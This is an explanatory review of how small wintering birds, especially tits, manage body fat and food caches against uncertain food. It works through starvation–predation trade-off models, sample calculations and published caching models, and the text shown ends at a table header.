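# Fat reserves, food caches and risk-sensitive foraging: how much animals store against uncertain food

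## How animals store energy and what storing costs

Animals use energy all the time but eat only at intervals, so they need stores to live on between meals. Behavioural ecologists call the energy an animal can draw on when it is not eating its *energy reserves*, which in birds and mammals are mostly body fat. Some species also hide or stockpile food to eat later, and this food is called a *cache*. Both kinds of store protect against starvation, but most animals with an uncertain food supply do not store as much as they can. In *The Ecological Costs of Avian Fat Storage*, Witter and Cuthill (1993) concluded from field patterns and experiments that birds actively keep their fat below the limits set by their bodies and surroundings, which suggests that storing fat has disadvantages.

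### A winter day and night

Much of the evidence comes from small songbirds in northern winters, especially tits (family Paridae, which includes the North American chickadees). The northern species weigh 8–20 g, and Brodin (2025), in *Food hoarders and non-hoarders in Paridae*, attributes much of their difficulty to their small size. A body produces heat throughout its bulk and loses it through its surface. An animal half as long as another of the same shape has a quarter of the surface but an eighth of the bulk, so each gram has twice as much surface to lose heat through. A 15 g tit therefore burns far more energy per gram on a winter night than a 150 g member of the crow family. Tits also have a high body temperature to maintain, which Brodin, Nilsson and Nord (2017), in *Adaptive temperature regulation in the little bird in winter*, put at 41–43 °C by day for a tit of 10–13 g, when the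 air may be 70–80 °C colder.

A small bird in winter wakes with much of the previous day's fat gone. It cannot forage in the dark, so it must eat enough during daylight to last all twenty-four hours. Haftorn (1989), in *Seasonal and Diurnal Body Weight Variations in Titmice*, followed tits in central Norway that had only six or seven hours to feed in midwinter. He baited an electronic balance with fat and sunflower seeds, read the weights from behind a window, and identified each bird by its coloured leg bands. Earlier workers had mostly trapped birds and pooled the records, which can hide how any one bird's weight changes. Between August 1987 and April 1988 he collected 13,291 weights from 61 tits of five species. The birds gained about 7–12% of their morning weight over a day and lost about the same amount overnight. In midwinter they gained weight roughly twice as fast per hour as in autumn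 or spring. Overnight losses can be larger in other songbirds. *Torpor-assisted migration* gives losses of between 2.9% and 14.7% of body mass across four small species, though those birds were on migration.

A rough calculation suggests that a swing of this size comes from the fat a small bird burns overnight. Brodin and colleagues put the resting expenditure of a small tit in winter at 45 kJ a day and the energy in a gram of fat at 37 kJ. Seventeen hours of rest then use about 32 kJ, or a little under 0.9 g of fat, which is 8% of the mass of an 11 g bird. In bad weather, when they add 20% to expenditure, the bird uses just over a gram in the same night. The Geophysical Institute in Alaska compares the black-capped chickadee's loss to that of a 165-pound (75 kg) man who spends a freezing night outdoors and is 15 pounds (7 kg) lighter by morning.

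Fat suits energy storage because it is light for the energy it holds. Mammals rely on carbohydrate for short-term storage, but carbohydrate binds a lot of water, which a flying animal would also have to carry.

Body weight also follows a seasonal cycle. Most of Haftorn's birds grew heavier through the autumn, peaked in December and then lost weight again. The seasonal rise was only 2–8% of their autumn weight, usually less than they gained in a single day. As the nights lengthen, a bird that wakes at the same weight every morning must still be heavier each evening to last the longer night. If its dawn weight also rises, it has an extra reserve for a morning when food is hard to find. Lehikoinen, whose models of the weight cycle Haftorn set out to test, used the term *winter fattening* only for this rise in dawn weight, and most of Haftorn's birds showed it. One dominant male great tit, which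 chased every other bird off the balance, instead lost weight from September onwards. Haftorn fed all of these birds, in an unusually mild winter, so his figures describe tits with a secure food supply.

The birds began to lose weight after December, although the coldest weeks were still to come and food still lay on the balance. Cold alone therefore does not explain the timing. Day length helped to predict evening weight in 17 of the 18 birds Haftorn analysed, and air temperature in only four.

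Small songbirds that winter in the lowlands could typically live on their fat for one or two nights. The white-winged snowfinch, which stays above the tree line in the Alps all year, carries more. Dirren, Niffenegger and Korner-Nievergelt (2026), in *Beyond Circannual Fattening*, measured fat in 1,386 snowfinches at Swiss bird feeders over seven winters. They estimated that females add 1.6 g of fat a day and males 2.0 g. Winter stores averaged 8.2 g in females and 8.7 g in males, which would last 5.0 and 4.2 nights without food. This assumes that the birds burn as much fat in an average night as they add in an average day. A storm that stopped them from feeding would also make them burn more fat each night, so their stores would probably run out sooner. Even if the estimate is well off, snowfinches would still last longer than lowland birds.

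### Fat, caches and lower spending

An animal that faces a gap in its food supply can live on fat, live on a cache, or use less energy until the gap closes. Brodin (2007), in *Theoretical models of adaptive energy management in small wintering birds*, treats fat, hoarding and lower body temperature at night as parts of one problem, because each helps a bird survive and each has drawbacks. An animal can use less energy by resting or by choosing a sheltered roost, as snowfinches do when they sleep in rock cavities. It can also let its body cool at night, which could cut a small bird's energy use by as much as half, according to *Predictability of food supply modulates nocturnal hypothermia in a small passerine*.

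*Larder hoarders* keep their food in one or a few defended places, such as a burrow chamber or a rock crevice. *Scatter hoarders* hide items singly or in small lots in many unguarded places. Other animals steal from both, a loss biologists call *pilferage*. Scatter hoarders lose more this way, according to *Cache Pilfering Risks Vary With Seed Species and Pilferers*, a study of rodents. A larder is easy to remember, but a thief that gets in can take everything. Scattering food limits the loss from any one theft, but the animal has to remember thousands of places.

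The tits that hoard are all scatter hoarders. A willow tit or a Siberian tit may hide 50,000 items or more in a year. Great tits and blue tits, close relatives of similar build, hide none. Hoarding tits also store food well before they need it. Lange, Walker and colleagues (2021), in *Seasonal changes in the hippocampal formation of hoarding and non-hoarding tits*, found that hoarding by willow tits in northern Finland peaked in September.

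If caches can replace body fat, hoarders should be able to carry less fat. Lange and colleagues found more fat on great tits than on willow tits, with both species fattest in November. But they caught most of the great tits in town, at baited traps, and most of the willow tits in the woods, so the two groups differed in food as well as in whether they hoard. Haftorn offered every bird the same food and found no sign that great tits fattened proportionally more towards midwinter than the hoarding species did. He measured the seasonal rise in weight, while Lange and colleagues measured the amount of fat on the bird, so both results can be right.

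### What a store costs

Witter and Cuthill grouped the costs of fat into six categories: metabolism, predation, injury, foraging, pathology and reproduction. They thought the evidence that fat is costly was convincing, but said key data were missing.

Fat can increase an animal's risk of being killed by predators in two ways. A heavier bird may take off and turn more slowly when a hawk attacks, though experiments are needed to determine how much. The extra deaths that result are called *mass-dependent predation*. To build up more fat, a bird must also spend longer foraging in the open and less time resting in cover. The extra deaths from this are called the *exposure cost*, and they would occur even if a fat bird could dodge a hawk as well as a lean one.

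The time of day when a bird puts on fat affects its risk of both starvation and predation. A bird that feeds heavily in the morning has reserves if the weather turns bad, but it carries the extra weight all day. One that waits until the afternoon stays lighter for most of the day but risks not finding enough food before dark. *Seasonal and Diurnal Body-Mass Fluctuations for Two Nonhoarding Species of Parus*, on great and blue tits in Sweden, describes these as the two leading explanations of daily weight gain.

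Carrying extra weight also takes energy. Brodin and colleagues assume in their model that a lean tit uses energy at three times its resting rate while it forages, and that a tit with 4 g of fat uses it at five times that rate, though 4 g is far more fat than the model ever predicts a bird will carry. A fat bird must eat more to stay fat, and so spends more time in view of predators.

Researchers have done less work on the other costs of storing fat. A heavier animal may injure itself more easily or forage less well, and large fat stores may harm its health or breeding.

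Cached food adds nothing to its owner's body weight, which avoids most of these drawbacks but creates others, such as theft. In an experiment described in *Incomplete recovery of seeds from scatterhoards by granivorous rodents*, kangaroo rats robbed 108 of 210 artificial caches in the first night, leaving at least one seed behind at 57 of them. The researchers did not detect that caches of 94 seeds fared worse than caches of 18. Because no animal had made or was guarding these caches, the result shows how fast rodents find buried seed, and a real owner may lose less.

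A scatter hoarder that carries food farther from its source and spaces its caches more widely loses fewer of them to theft but uses more energy hiding them. *Food Availability and Animal Space Use Both Determine Cache Density*, a study of Eurasian red squirrels, explains this trade-off.

Finding the food again also uses energy, some of it perhaps in the brain. In figures that Brodin (2025) collected, the hippocampus, a region birds use to remember places, takes up 2.25 mm³ per gram of body mass in the most specialised hoarding tits and 1.04 mm³ in non-hoarders. Nervous tissue uses a lot of energy, and Brodin suspects that better memory leaves hoarders with weaker skills elsewhere, such as in solving new problems. The sample is small (ten values), but the difference is large.

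### Why small birds, and which other animals

The "little bird in winter", as the literature calls it, became the standard case as much because it is practical to study as because it lives so close to starvation. Its reserves last only a night or two, so a poor decision about food can kill it before the next day is out. Broggi, Nilsson and colleagues (2019) note in *Mass or pace?* that small northern songbirds cannot store large reserves and must cover their needs day by day as the days shorten and food runs down. Researchers can weigh a free-living bird repeatedly without touching it, and most of its weight change from dawn to dusk is fat. They also know a small tit's energy budget well enough to put numbers into a model. The tit family includes both hoarders and non-hoarders of similar size that live through the same winters, so researchers can compare them.

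Animals with uneven food supplies store energy over different time scales and at different costs. Many rodents store much of their energy as seeds, and theft matters more for them than agility in flight. The alpine marmot instead lives underground on its fat for six or seven months, away from many of the dangers a foraging tit faces. Ducks such as eiders store fat for later and can break down their own body protein when food runs short.

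Shorebirds store fat for long flights as well as for bad weather, and their reserves are harder to judge from body mass. When sanderlings refuel on migration, their flight muscles grow too, according to *Seasonal changes in body mass, body composition and food requirements*, so some of the added weight may help to carry the rest.

A missed meal is rarely dangerous for humans, so researchers study longer food shortages. They ask whether *food insecurity*, meaning limited or unpredictable access to food, leads people to store extra fat as a buffer. Supporters of this idea call it the insurance hypothesis. Researchers also ask why fat reserves often keep growing where food never runs out.

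### Two meanings of "risk"

Writers on foraging use "risk" in two senses. It can mean the chance of harm, as in ordinary speech and in "predation risk". In much of the research on food choice, it means *variance*, the spread of food returns around their average.

Suppose one feeder always gives four seeds a visit, and another gives either none or eight with equal chances. Both average four seeds, but the variance (the average squared distance from the mean) is 0 at the steady feeder and 16 at the variable one. If a hawk perches above the steady feeder, that feeder becomes the more dangerous place to eat, but its variance is still 0.

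In *risk-sensitive foraging*, "risk" means variance in returns. An animal chooses between food sources by their variance as well as their average return, whether or not a predator is involved. For a hungry animal, variance can also increase the chance of harm, since a bird with little fat may die after one poor afternoon that a fatter bird would survive. It therefore helps to use *risk* for the chance of harm and *variance* for the spread of returns.

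### Rival answers to why stores stop where they do

One explanation is that an animal stores energy up to its *optimal reserve level*, the amount at which its total chance of dying from starvation, predation and every other cause is lowest.

Another possibility is that animals follow simple rules, such as eating when hungry or fattening as the days shorten, and that these rules determine how much they store.

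Animals may store as much energy as food and feeding time allow. Gosler (1996), in *Environmental and social determinants of winter fat storage in the Great Tit*, described this as the general assumption about lean winter birds until theorists began to treat leanness as a strategy.

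## The case that reserves balance starvation against predation

Fat keeps a bird alive longer when snow or ice covers its food. A bird in danger only of starving should therefore carry as much fat as it can, while one in danger only from hawks should stay as lean as possible. Lima (1986), in *Predation Risk and Unpredictable Feeding Conditions*, proposed that a wintering bird's weight is a compromise between starvation and predation, which biologists call the *starvation–predation trade-off*. He considered both the extra time a bird spends exposed to predators while feeding to gain fat and the greater chance that a heavier bird will be caught.

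Lima simulated winters in which birds sometimes could not feed, to find the weight that gave them the best chance of surviving. He predicted that birds should be heavier where spells without food are more frequent or harsher, and lighter where predators are more dangerous. He also predicted lighter birds in warmer weather and heavier birds where food is abundant. The trade-off between starvation and predation explains why birds carry less fat than they could. Lima also used it to explain why birds of one species tend to be heavier farther north and in midwinter. This is weak evidence, since a bird that simply fattened as the days shortened would show the same patterns.

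### Why a little fat prevents most starvation

Fat gives a bird time to find its next meal, and long runs of bad luck are much rarer than short ones. A resting tit that uses 45 kJ a day burns about 0.05 g of fat an hour. Suppose, for simplicity, that in bad weather it has an 82% chance of finding nothing in any hour, whatever happened in the hour before. Half a gram of fat keeps it alive for ten hours, and the chance of ten empty hours in a row is about 14%. A full gram lasts twenty hours, and the chance falls to about 2%. Each further half gram makes starvation about seven times less likely.

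In *Fatness and fitness*, Higginson, McNamara and Houston (2016) explain why starvation falls steeply with reserves in their model. Each equal increase in reserves cuts the chance of starving by a constant factor, so the fall is exponential. The chance that a forager starves is also close to an exponential function of its reserves in a range of other models.

### The optimum, worked through

The dangers can now go into one formula. Let x be the fat a bird carries, in grams. Its chance of dying on a given day is then roughly

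D(x) = A·e^(−kx) + b + c·x

The term A·e^(−kx) is the daily chance of starvation. A is that chance for a bird with no fat, and k sets how quickly it falls with each gram of fat. The rest of the formula is the daily chance of being killed by a predator, where b is the chance for a bird with no fat and c is the amount each gram adds to it.

A little more fat lowers the starvation term at the rate kA·e^(−kx) and raises the predation term at the rate c. A lean bird gains more than it loses by fattening, and a very fat bird loses more than it gains. The best reserve, x*, lies where the two rates are equal:

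kA·e^(−kx*) = c

Dividing both sides by kA and taking natural logarithms gives

x* = ln(kA/c) / k

As an illustration with made-up values, let A = 0.01, k = 4 per gram and c = 0.0002. Then kA/c is 200, its natural logarithm is 5.30, and the best reserve is 1.32 g. The table shows the effect of changing one value at a time. Deaths are per 100,000 bird-days, where one bird-day is one bird living through one day.

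| Case | Best reserve | Starvation deaths | Extra predation deaths due to fat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting values | 1.32 g | 5 | 26 |
| Fat twice as dangerous (c = 0.0004) | 1.15 g | 10 | 46 |
| Starvation falls half as fast with fat (k = 2) | 2.30 g | 10 | 46 |
| Bird with no fat twice as likely to starve (A = 0.02) | 1.50 g | 5 | 30 |

Doubling c, the danger of carrying fat, lowers the best reserve by only 0.17 g, because the best reserve depends on the logarithm of c. Halving k, as longer food shortages would, raises it by almost a gram.

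Substituting x* into the starvation term gives c/k, so starvation at the optimum does not depend on A. If shortages become twice as frequent, birds that adjust perfectly carry more fat and starve no more often, but predators kill more of them. If shortages become longer, birds carry more fat and still starve more often.

At the best reserve, a little more fat would raise the risk of predation by as much as it lowers the risk of starvation, but the two risks can be very different in size. With the starting values, the extra predation caused by fat kills about five times as many birds as starvation does, and that excludes birds that predators would have caught even if lean. In a model built on the time and energy budget of a 19 g songbird, total mortality was also lowest at an intermediate level of reserves, where predators killed far more birds than hunger did. Finding few starved birds in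 the field therefore does not show that starvation has little influence on fat.

This imbalance is common, but in the formula starvation can become the larger danger if the best reserve is very small and predators rarely catch lean birds.

The constant b does not appear in x*. A hawk that catches fat and lean birds equally often kills more birds but gives them no reason to be leaner. If c is 0, there is no finite optimum, because each extra gram lowers the chance of starving and adds no danger, so the bird should store as much fat as its body can hold. Higginson and colleagues found similarly in their fuller model that, without predation during foraging, an animal should keep feeding until its reserves are very high. But even a very small c sets a limit. When c is a hundredth of its starting value, the best reserve is still only 2.48 g.

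Carrying too little fat raises mortality more than carrying too much. With the starting values, carrying half a gram less than the optimum adds about 22 deaths per 100,000 bird-days, while carrying half a gram more adds about 6. Higginson and colleagues found this asymmetry with every set of values they tried, and also when they added famines or made predation rise steeply with reserves. If they are right, natural selection acts strongly against birds that are too lean and only weakly against birds that are too fat.

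### Two ways in which fat exposes a bird to predators

The constant c combines the exposure cost with mass-dependent predation. McNamara, Higginson and Verhulst (2015), in *The influence of the starvation–predation trade‐off*, keep them apart in a model of how large a warm-blooded animal should be. They write the death rate as

μ = φ·S(τ) + ρ·α·β

The starvation term is φS(τ), where φ is the rate at which feeding is interrupted and S(τ) is the chance that an interruption lasts longer than the animal's reserves. The predation term is ραβ, where ρ is the share of the day the animal spends foraging, α is the rate at which predators attack while it forages, and β is the chance that an attack kills it. Extra fat raises both ρ (the exposure cost) and β (mass-dependent predation).

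Suppose an extra gram of fat raises a bird's foraging time from 50% to 51% of the day. Its chance of being killed by a predator rises by 2%, even if it dodges attacks as well as before. If the gram also makes each attack 3% more likely to succeed, the total rise is about 5%.

In their standard case, McNamara and his co-authors model a 45 g bird that is attacked about once every ten days and has its feeding interrupted about as often. Only one interruption in 26 lasts longer than a day. A bird with one day's reserves therefore has about a 0.4% chance of starving each day, compared with about 0.05% for a bird with two days' reserves. The bird does best in this case when it is 20–30% fat, which is enough for roughly two or three days.

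Either cost is enough to stop a bird from fattening without limit. Brodin (2001), in *Mass-dependent predation and metabolic expenditure in wintering birds*, noted that recent measurements had found only a small effect of extra mass on predation and a large one on energy use. If so, exposure while foraging could matter more than clumsiness in escape, and the trade-off would not be refuted if fat birds escaped as well as lean ones.

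In models by Houston and Bednekoff (1994), mass-dependent predation generally reduced both how much birds foraged and the reserves they carried.

### Finding the best decision for every hour

The formula assumes a bird keeps one weight all winter. A real bird decides many times a day whether to feed or rest, and its best choice depends on its fat reserves and the remaining daylight. Modellers solve this problem with *stochastic dynamic programming*, which finds the best action for each state and time by working backwards from a final time.

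In this example, which uses invented odds, a bird has two periods of daylight left, early and late afternoon. Its *state* is its reserves, from 0 to 4 units, and it dies if they reach 0. In each period it chooses between two *actions*, resting and foraging. If it rests, it is safe from hawks and burns 1 unit. If it forages, it also burns 1 unit but has a 90% chance of finding 2. Hawks kill 2% of foraging birds that have 1 or 2 units and 4% of those that have more. The bird needs at least 2 units at dusk to survive the night, so the *terminal reward*, the value of each state at the end, is 1 for 2 or more units and 0 otherwise.

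The backward pass begins with the late afternoon. A bird with 3 or 4 units should rest, because it will still have enough at dusk. A bird with 1 or 2 units dies in the night if it rests, so it should forage. Its chance of surviving is then 0.98 × 0.9, or 0.88.

We can use these answers to calculate the values for the early afternoon. If a bird with 2 units forages and succeeds, it will have 3 units in the late afternoon, which is worth 1. If it fails, it will have 1 unit, which is worth 0.88. Its overall chance is 0.98 × (0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.88), or 0.97. Resting would leave it with 1 unit and a chance of 0.88, so it should forage. We can calculate the values for the other states in the same way.

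| Reserves | Early afternoon | Late afternoon |
|---|---|---|
| 1 unit | forage (0.78) | forage (0.88) |
| 2 units | forage (0.97) | forage (0.88) |
| 3 units | forage (0.95) | rest (1.00) |
| 4 units | rest (1.00) | rest (1.00) |

The numbers in brackets are the chances of living until morning. A bird with 3 units should forage early in the afternoon and rest later, so the best action depends on the time as well as the state. In the early afternoon, a bird with 2 units is slightly more likely to survive than one with 3, because both need one successful trip and the third unit only makes that trip more dangerous.

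A *forward simulation* then models individual birds through the afternoon, each following the table but with its own random outcomes. Of 1,000 birds that start with 2 units, about 968 should survive until morning, 22 should be killed by the hawk and 10 should starve.

Brodin and colleagues' model of a small tit uses the same method on a much larger scale. The bird makes a decision every five minutes for 100 days, in good or bad weather, with 100 possible levels of body fat and 20 of body temperature. That gives about 4,000 combinations at each of 28,896 time steps, or more than 100 million decisions. A bird scores 1 if it is alive at daybreak after the last night of winter. Because a real bird cannot know when that will be, the model allows winter to end on any day from the 80th onwards.

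Brodin and colleagues then simulated 1,000 birds, which fed intensively in the morning. In the afternoon, the birds switched to a safer but less rewarding way of feeding whenever they were well on the way to the fat they needed by dusk. They gained 0.74 g a day, which is typical of real tits in winter. This match is only limited support for the model, because the model uses the energy needs of real tits, which largely determine how much a bird has to gain.

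None of this requires a bird to calculate. The modellers assume that natural selection has favoured birds that behave much as the best rule prescribes, perhaps by following simpler habits.

In some models the best rule is simple. Higginson and colleagues modelled an animal that can forage, with some danger, or rest in a safe refuge. It should forage when its reserves are at or below a threshold and otherwise rest. If moving between the refuge and the feeding place is dangerous, two thresholds work better than one. The animal feeds until its reserves reach the upper threshold, then rests until they fall to the lower one, so it makes fewer trips. Both thresholds are lower when there are more predators.

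In that model, every animal follows the same rule, but luck in finding food makes some fatter than others. An animal's reserves at one moment poorly predict its reserves much later. A researcher who weighs a group of birds only once may therefore mistake differences in luck for differences in strategy.

### Predictions about food, weather and day length

Houston and McNamara (1993), in *A Theoretical Investigation of the Fat Reserves and Mortality Levels*, compared two versions of the trade-off. In one, a bird chose between foraging and resting. In the other, it also chose how hard to forage, and the options that brought in more energy were more dangerous. Houston and McNamara looked for the fat level with the lowest total mortality in each environment.

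Birds carried more fat at dusk when feeding conditions were more variable, whether because they were less likely to find food or because they were interrupted more often. The extra fat did not fully protect them, and more of them starved. Across environments, the fattest birds can therefore also be the most likely to starve. Predation usually remained the larger cause of death, but the gap narrowed as conditions grew worse.

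Two kinds of bad conditions together can also increase reserves by more than the sum of their separate effects, as in the model of the 19 g songbird. In the worked formula, doubling A adds 0.17 g to the best reserve and halving k adds 0.98 g, but doing both adds 1.32 g.

Models differ on whether abundant food makes birds heavier. Lima predicted that it should. Houston and McNamara found that more food lowered dusk reserves, unless food was already very plentiful. In the model by Brodin and colleagues, 10% more food reduced the birds' weight by about 0.2 g, but a further increase raised it slightly, because the birds began to spend less of the night with a lowered body temperature. Plentiful food probably has opposing effects. It lets a bird maintain its fat with less time in the open, which favours more fat, and it lets a bird recover quickly from a bad day, which favours less. Researchers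 therefore cannot conclude much from finding fatter or leaner birds at a well-stocked feeder unless they also know how reliable the food is.

Shorter days should raise fat at both dawn and dusk, and so should higher overnight energy use, even if day length stays the same. Day length helped to predict evening weight in nearly all of Haftorn's tits, which fits the first prediction. Air temperature seldom did, which fits Lima's prediction about warmth less well, although these birds were well fed and the winter was mild.

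### When predators also interrupt feeding

In the simplest version of the trade-off, the level of predation is constant and birds always carry less fat when predators are more dangerous. However, Rands and Cuthill (2001), in *Separating the effects of predation risk and interrupted foraging upon mass changes*, noted that some earlier experiments had found lower reserves when predation risk rose and others had found higher ones.

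A hawk also interrupts feeding, much as a snowstorm does, because birds stay in cover while it is nearby. More hawks can therefore raise both the danger of carrying fat and the danger of running out of it.

In the worked formula, hawks can lower or raise the best reserve, depending on how much they increase the danger of carrying fat and how much they interrupt feeding. If hawks double c, the danger of each gram of fat, and make interruptions 50% more frequent, which raises A by half, the best reserve falls from 1.32 g to 1.25 g. If interruptions double and c rises by half, it increases to 1.40 g. Longer interruptions have a stronger effect than more frequent ones. If c doubles but longer spells in cover lower k from 4 to 3, the best reserve rises to 1.44 g. In the hourly example above, that change in k corresponds to an increase in the chance of an empty hour from 82% to 86%.

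McNamara, Barta and colleagues (2005), in *A theoretical investigation of the effect of predators on foraging behaviour*, modelled a bird's encounters with predators as separate events. They argued that models with constant predation cannot predict how a bird should respond to the *sight* of a predator. In their model the best body mass could go up or down, depending on the predator's biology. This might matter because a hawk that strikes and moves on interrupts feeding for only a few minutes, while one that perches nearby for hours may prevent it for most of a winter day.

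According to Brodin (2007), the same environmental change may raise or lower reserves depending on whether it is temporary or permanent, a result that researchers could hardly have reached without models.

If the trade-off allows more predators to make birds either fatter or leaner, it is more realistic but harder to refute, because a change in either direction proves little by itself. A useful experiment has to vary the danger of attack and the time available for feeding separately, or measure both.

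### Where the argument can fail

In a hard winter, food may limit a bird's reserves before predation risk does. In the basic version of the model by Brodin and colleagues, the birds never rested in daylight. They could feed more or less cautiously, but they had no spare time to avoid predators altogether. They could choose how fast to fatten or when to rest only when food was more than 10% richer. A tit without that choice weighs about as much as a day's feeding allows, so its weight is weak evidence of how it balances starvation against predation.

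Slow digestion can also prevent a bird from eating everything it needs in one large meal before dark. In a model that tracked both a bird's fat and the food in its stomach, slower digestion spread feeding more evenly through the day and raised the best level of fat. But the stomach was generally not full, even when the limits on digestion were fairly severe. Variable food had a greater effect on when birds fed, leading them to feed heavily in the morning. Digestion seems to modify the trade-off between starvation and predation rather than replace it.

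Small fat reserves may also not make a bird any easier to catch. Brodin and colleagues assume that a bird can carry up to 1 g of fat before it loses agility, and that the danger then rises at an increasing rate. If so, predators could limit the fat of a bird that needs less than 1 g only through the time it spends feeding. Total mortality also changes little just above the optimum, as the half-gram example showed. If researchers found birds somewhat fatter than the model predicts, they could therefore be unable to tell whether the model is wrong or selection is too weak to reduce the birds' reserves.

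On the starvation side, McNamara, Higginson and Verhulst assume that interruptions are rare enough for an animal to regain its full reserves before the next one. Their formula therefore underestimates the danger of a second storm that arrives while a bird is still thin, and the added danger probably favours extra fat.

Most of these models also assume that an animal's only aim is to stay alive. That suits a small bird in midwinter, but animals also have to grow and breed, and the best behaviour depends on the goal. *General Results concerning the Trade-Off between Gaining Energy and Avoiding Predation* distinguishes two cases. An animal that must reach a fixed state, such as adult size, should under simple conditions minimise its danger per unit gained. If one feeding place yields 1 g a day with a 0.1% chance of death and another yields 3 g with a 0.2% chance, the second is more dangerous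 per day but safer per gram. An animal that must survive until a fixed time should, under simple conditions, behave the same way throughout. If danger rises with the square of feeding speed, feeding at double speed for one hour yields the same food as feeding at normal speed for two, but is twice as dangerous.

Animals also use their reserves to breed, which can change how much fat is best. In *The Dynamics of Honesty*, a model of sexual ornaments, an animal chooses in each of 100 periods whether to forage or rest, and how much energy to put into growing its ornament. Its final success depends on the size of the ornament, not on how much energy it has left. Dall and Boyd (2002), in *Provisioning under the risk of starvation*, model a parent that must repeatedly choose between foraging and feeding its young while it risks starving itself. Such a parent may do best with less fat than would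 keep it safest, while an animal that must save energy before it breeds may do best with more.

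## Alternatives to body fat: food caches and cooler nights

Models of caching birds produce hoards of limited size, even though a seed hidden under bark does not slow its owner's escape from a hawk. In the worked formula for the best reserve, a store that adds no danger has no upper limit. But a hoarding bird has to spend time in the open replacing food that other animals steal or whose location it forgets.

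### Should a hoarder stay lean until evening?

Early theory about caching birds dealt with when a hoarder should fatten as well as how much food it should hide. McNamara, Houston and Krebs (1990) published the first dynamic model of energy management in a caching songbird. They assumed that caches give a bird a rich and reliable meal late in the day. If so, a hoarder should lose weight early in the day, which keeps it light while hawks are about, and then fatten quickly on its caches before dark. A bird without caches cannot count on eating well in the last hour, so it should start to fatten earlier.

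Hoarding tits in the wild tend to gain weight early in the day, rather than delaying it as predicted. Haftorn found that willow tits, which hoard, were clearly heavier at noon than at dawn, and that hoarding and non-hoarding tits gained weight in much the same daily pattern. Lilliendahl (1997) found that willow tits gained weight faster in the morning, while great tits, which do not hoard, gained more evenly through the day. Hurly (1992) thought his captive marsh tits showed the predicted delay. But Pravosudov and Lucas (2001), in *A dynamic model of short-term energy management*, re-examined the curves for his four birds and found that two had gained weight almost steadily and only one had lost weight around midday.

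Brodin (2000), in *Why do hoarding birds gain fat in winter in the wrong way?*, looked for conditions under which a hoarder in a northern winter forest should fatten in the morning. He varied the model's assumptions and got that result only when a small load of fat added no danger. The birds in his model then fattened in the morning to a safe level and switched to hoarding, but only if they could not store all of their food, or if retrieving caches gave less energy than foraging in good weather. If Brodin was right, the morning weight gain of willow tits is indirect evidence that hawks catch slightly fat birds no more often than lean ones. Pravosudov and Lucas disagreed, for reasons that depend on how their own model works.

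### A model with two stores

Their bird resembles a willow tit or a chickadee. It weighs 8 g without fat and can carry up to 4 g of fat. The model tracks two state variables, the bird's fat and the number of items in its hoard, which can hold up to 300. A seven-hour December day is divided into 21 periods of 20 minutes. In each period the bird takes one of four actions: it forages and eats, forages and caches, retrieves caches, or rests. A non-caching bird can only forage and eat, or rest. Pravosudov and Lucas found the best action for each state and time by stochastic dynamic programming, the backward calculation described earlier, and then simulated birds that took those actions.

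In each foraging period the bird finds zero to six items, three on average, each worth 0.064 g of fat. Retrieval brings in five or six items, if the hoard holds that many. Foraging and retrieval both burn energy at eight times the bird's nighttime resting rate. The bird is safe from predators while resting, but when active it has a 1 in 1,500 chance of being attacked in each period. An attack kills it about 8% of the time if it is lean and 17% of the time if it is at its maximum fat. Theft and forgetting together remove half of any hoard in 20 days, a rate Brodin had measured in Swedish willow tits. The air temperature is always −5 °C.

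For their main result, Pravosudov and Lucas held the average foraging yield constant and changed only its variance. At their baseline variance of 0.01, the catch in a typical period differs from the average of three items by about one and a half. Deaths in the table are per 10,000 bird-days.

| Variance in foraging success | Cached items at dawn | Deaths, caching birds | Deaths, non-caching birds |
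|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.07 | 6.29 | 6.29 |
| 0.004 | 9.6 | 6.64 | 6.77 |
| 0.01 (baseline) | 29.1 | 7.07 | 8.08 |
| 0.02 | 45.1 | 7.38 | 9.75 |

When every period brings the same amount of food, a hoard has no use as insurance, and caching and non-caching birds behave alike. As the food supply becomes more variable, the hoard grows to about 45 items. Caching prevents about two-thirds of the extra deaths that the highest variance causes. Over a 100-day winter at that variance, about 7.1% of caching birds would die, compared with 9.3% of non-caching birds. The advantage is modest, and caching birds get most of their energy from ordinary foraging. They turn to their caches mainly when foraging has failed.

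Field observations fit the idea that hoards serve as insurance. Some northern tits cache about 10% of the food they find in midwinter. Eurasian nuthatches retrieve their caches mostly when conditions are bad.

A hoarder can also carry much less fat. At baseline it has 0.70 g at dawn, compared with 1.55 g for a bird that lives like a non-hoarder because its caches vanish too fast to be worth making. The hoarder's 30 or so cached items are worth another 1.9 g of fat, so it has more energy in total while carrying less than half as much fat.

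### Why the hoard stops growing

Raising the limit on the hoard from 300 items to 400 changed nothing, so the trade-offs in the model, rather than the limit, keep the hoard small.

A rough calculation from the model's equations shows that a gram of fat takes about five times as much extra foraging to maintain as a gram's worth of caches. With average luck, a 9 g bird has to forage for 12 or 13 of its 21 periods to cover what it burns in a day and a night. With an extra gram of fat, it burns about 7% more and has to forage in the open for another 35 minutes a day. A gram's worth of caches is about 16 items. If the caches have a half-life of 20 days, the bird loses 3.4% of them a day, which it can replace with six or seven minutes of extra foraging.

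Each further item also brings less benefit. A bird gains net energy about three times as fast by retrieving food as by foraging, so an hour of retrieving yields roughly the fat it needs for a night. That uses up 16 or 17 items, so a hoard of 30 covers nearly two very bad days. A larger hoard helps only in a longer run of bad luck, which is rarer, yet each added item needs as much upkeep as the last. When Pravosudov and Lucas doubled the number of items a bird could retrieve in a period, the best hoard size fell by 22%, as one would expect if the bird stores only what it may need in an emergency.

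The upkeep depends on how fast caches disappear. The second column of the next table shows the same rough calculation for each half-life, and the other columns show the model's results.

| Half-life of caches | Daily foraging to maintain a cached gram | Cached items | Fat at dawn | Deaths per 10,000 bird-days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 days | 6–7 minutes | 30 | 0.70 g | 7.07 |
| 10 days | 13 minutes | 28 | 0.74 g | 7.40 |
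| 5 days | 25 minutes | 18 | 1.02 g | 7.97 |
| 2.5 days | 46 minutes | 0 | 1.55 g | 8.08 |

At a half-life of 2.5 days, maintaining a gram in caches takes more than the 35 minutes of foraging needed to carry it as fat, so the bird stops caching and lives on its body fat. The calculation leaves out variance, retrieval time and the extra danger of being heavy, so the close agreement is partly luck. It still shows why there should be a threshold.

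This threshold matters because researchers disagree about how long real caches last. Some who tracked marsh tits' caches concluded that the caches last only a few days, which would put the birds close to the point where caching is no longer worthwhile. Brodin suspected that the researchers' feeders had inflated these losses. If he was right, caches in an ordinary forest last much longer.

The quality of the food supply has a less obvious effect. Pravosudov and Lucas changed the average foraging yield while keeping the variance at its baseline.

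| Average yield per 20 minutes | Cached items | Fat at dawn | Deaths per 10,000 bird-days |
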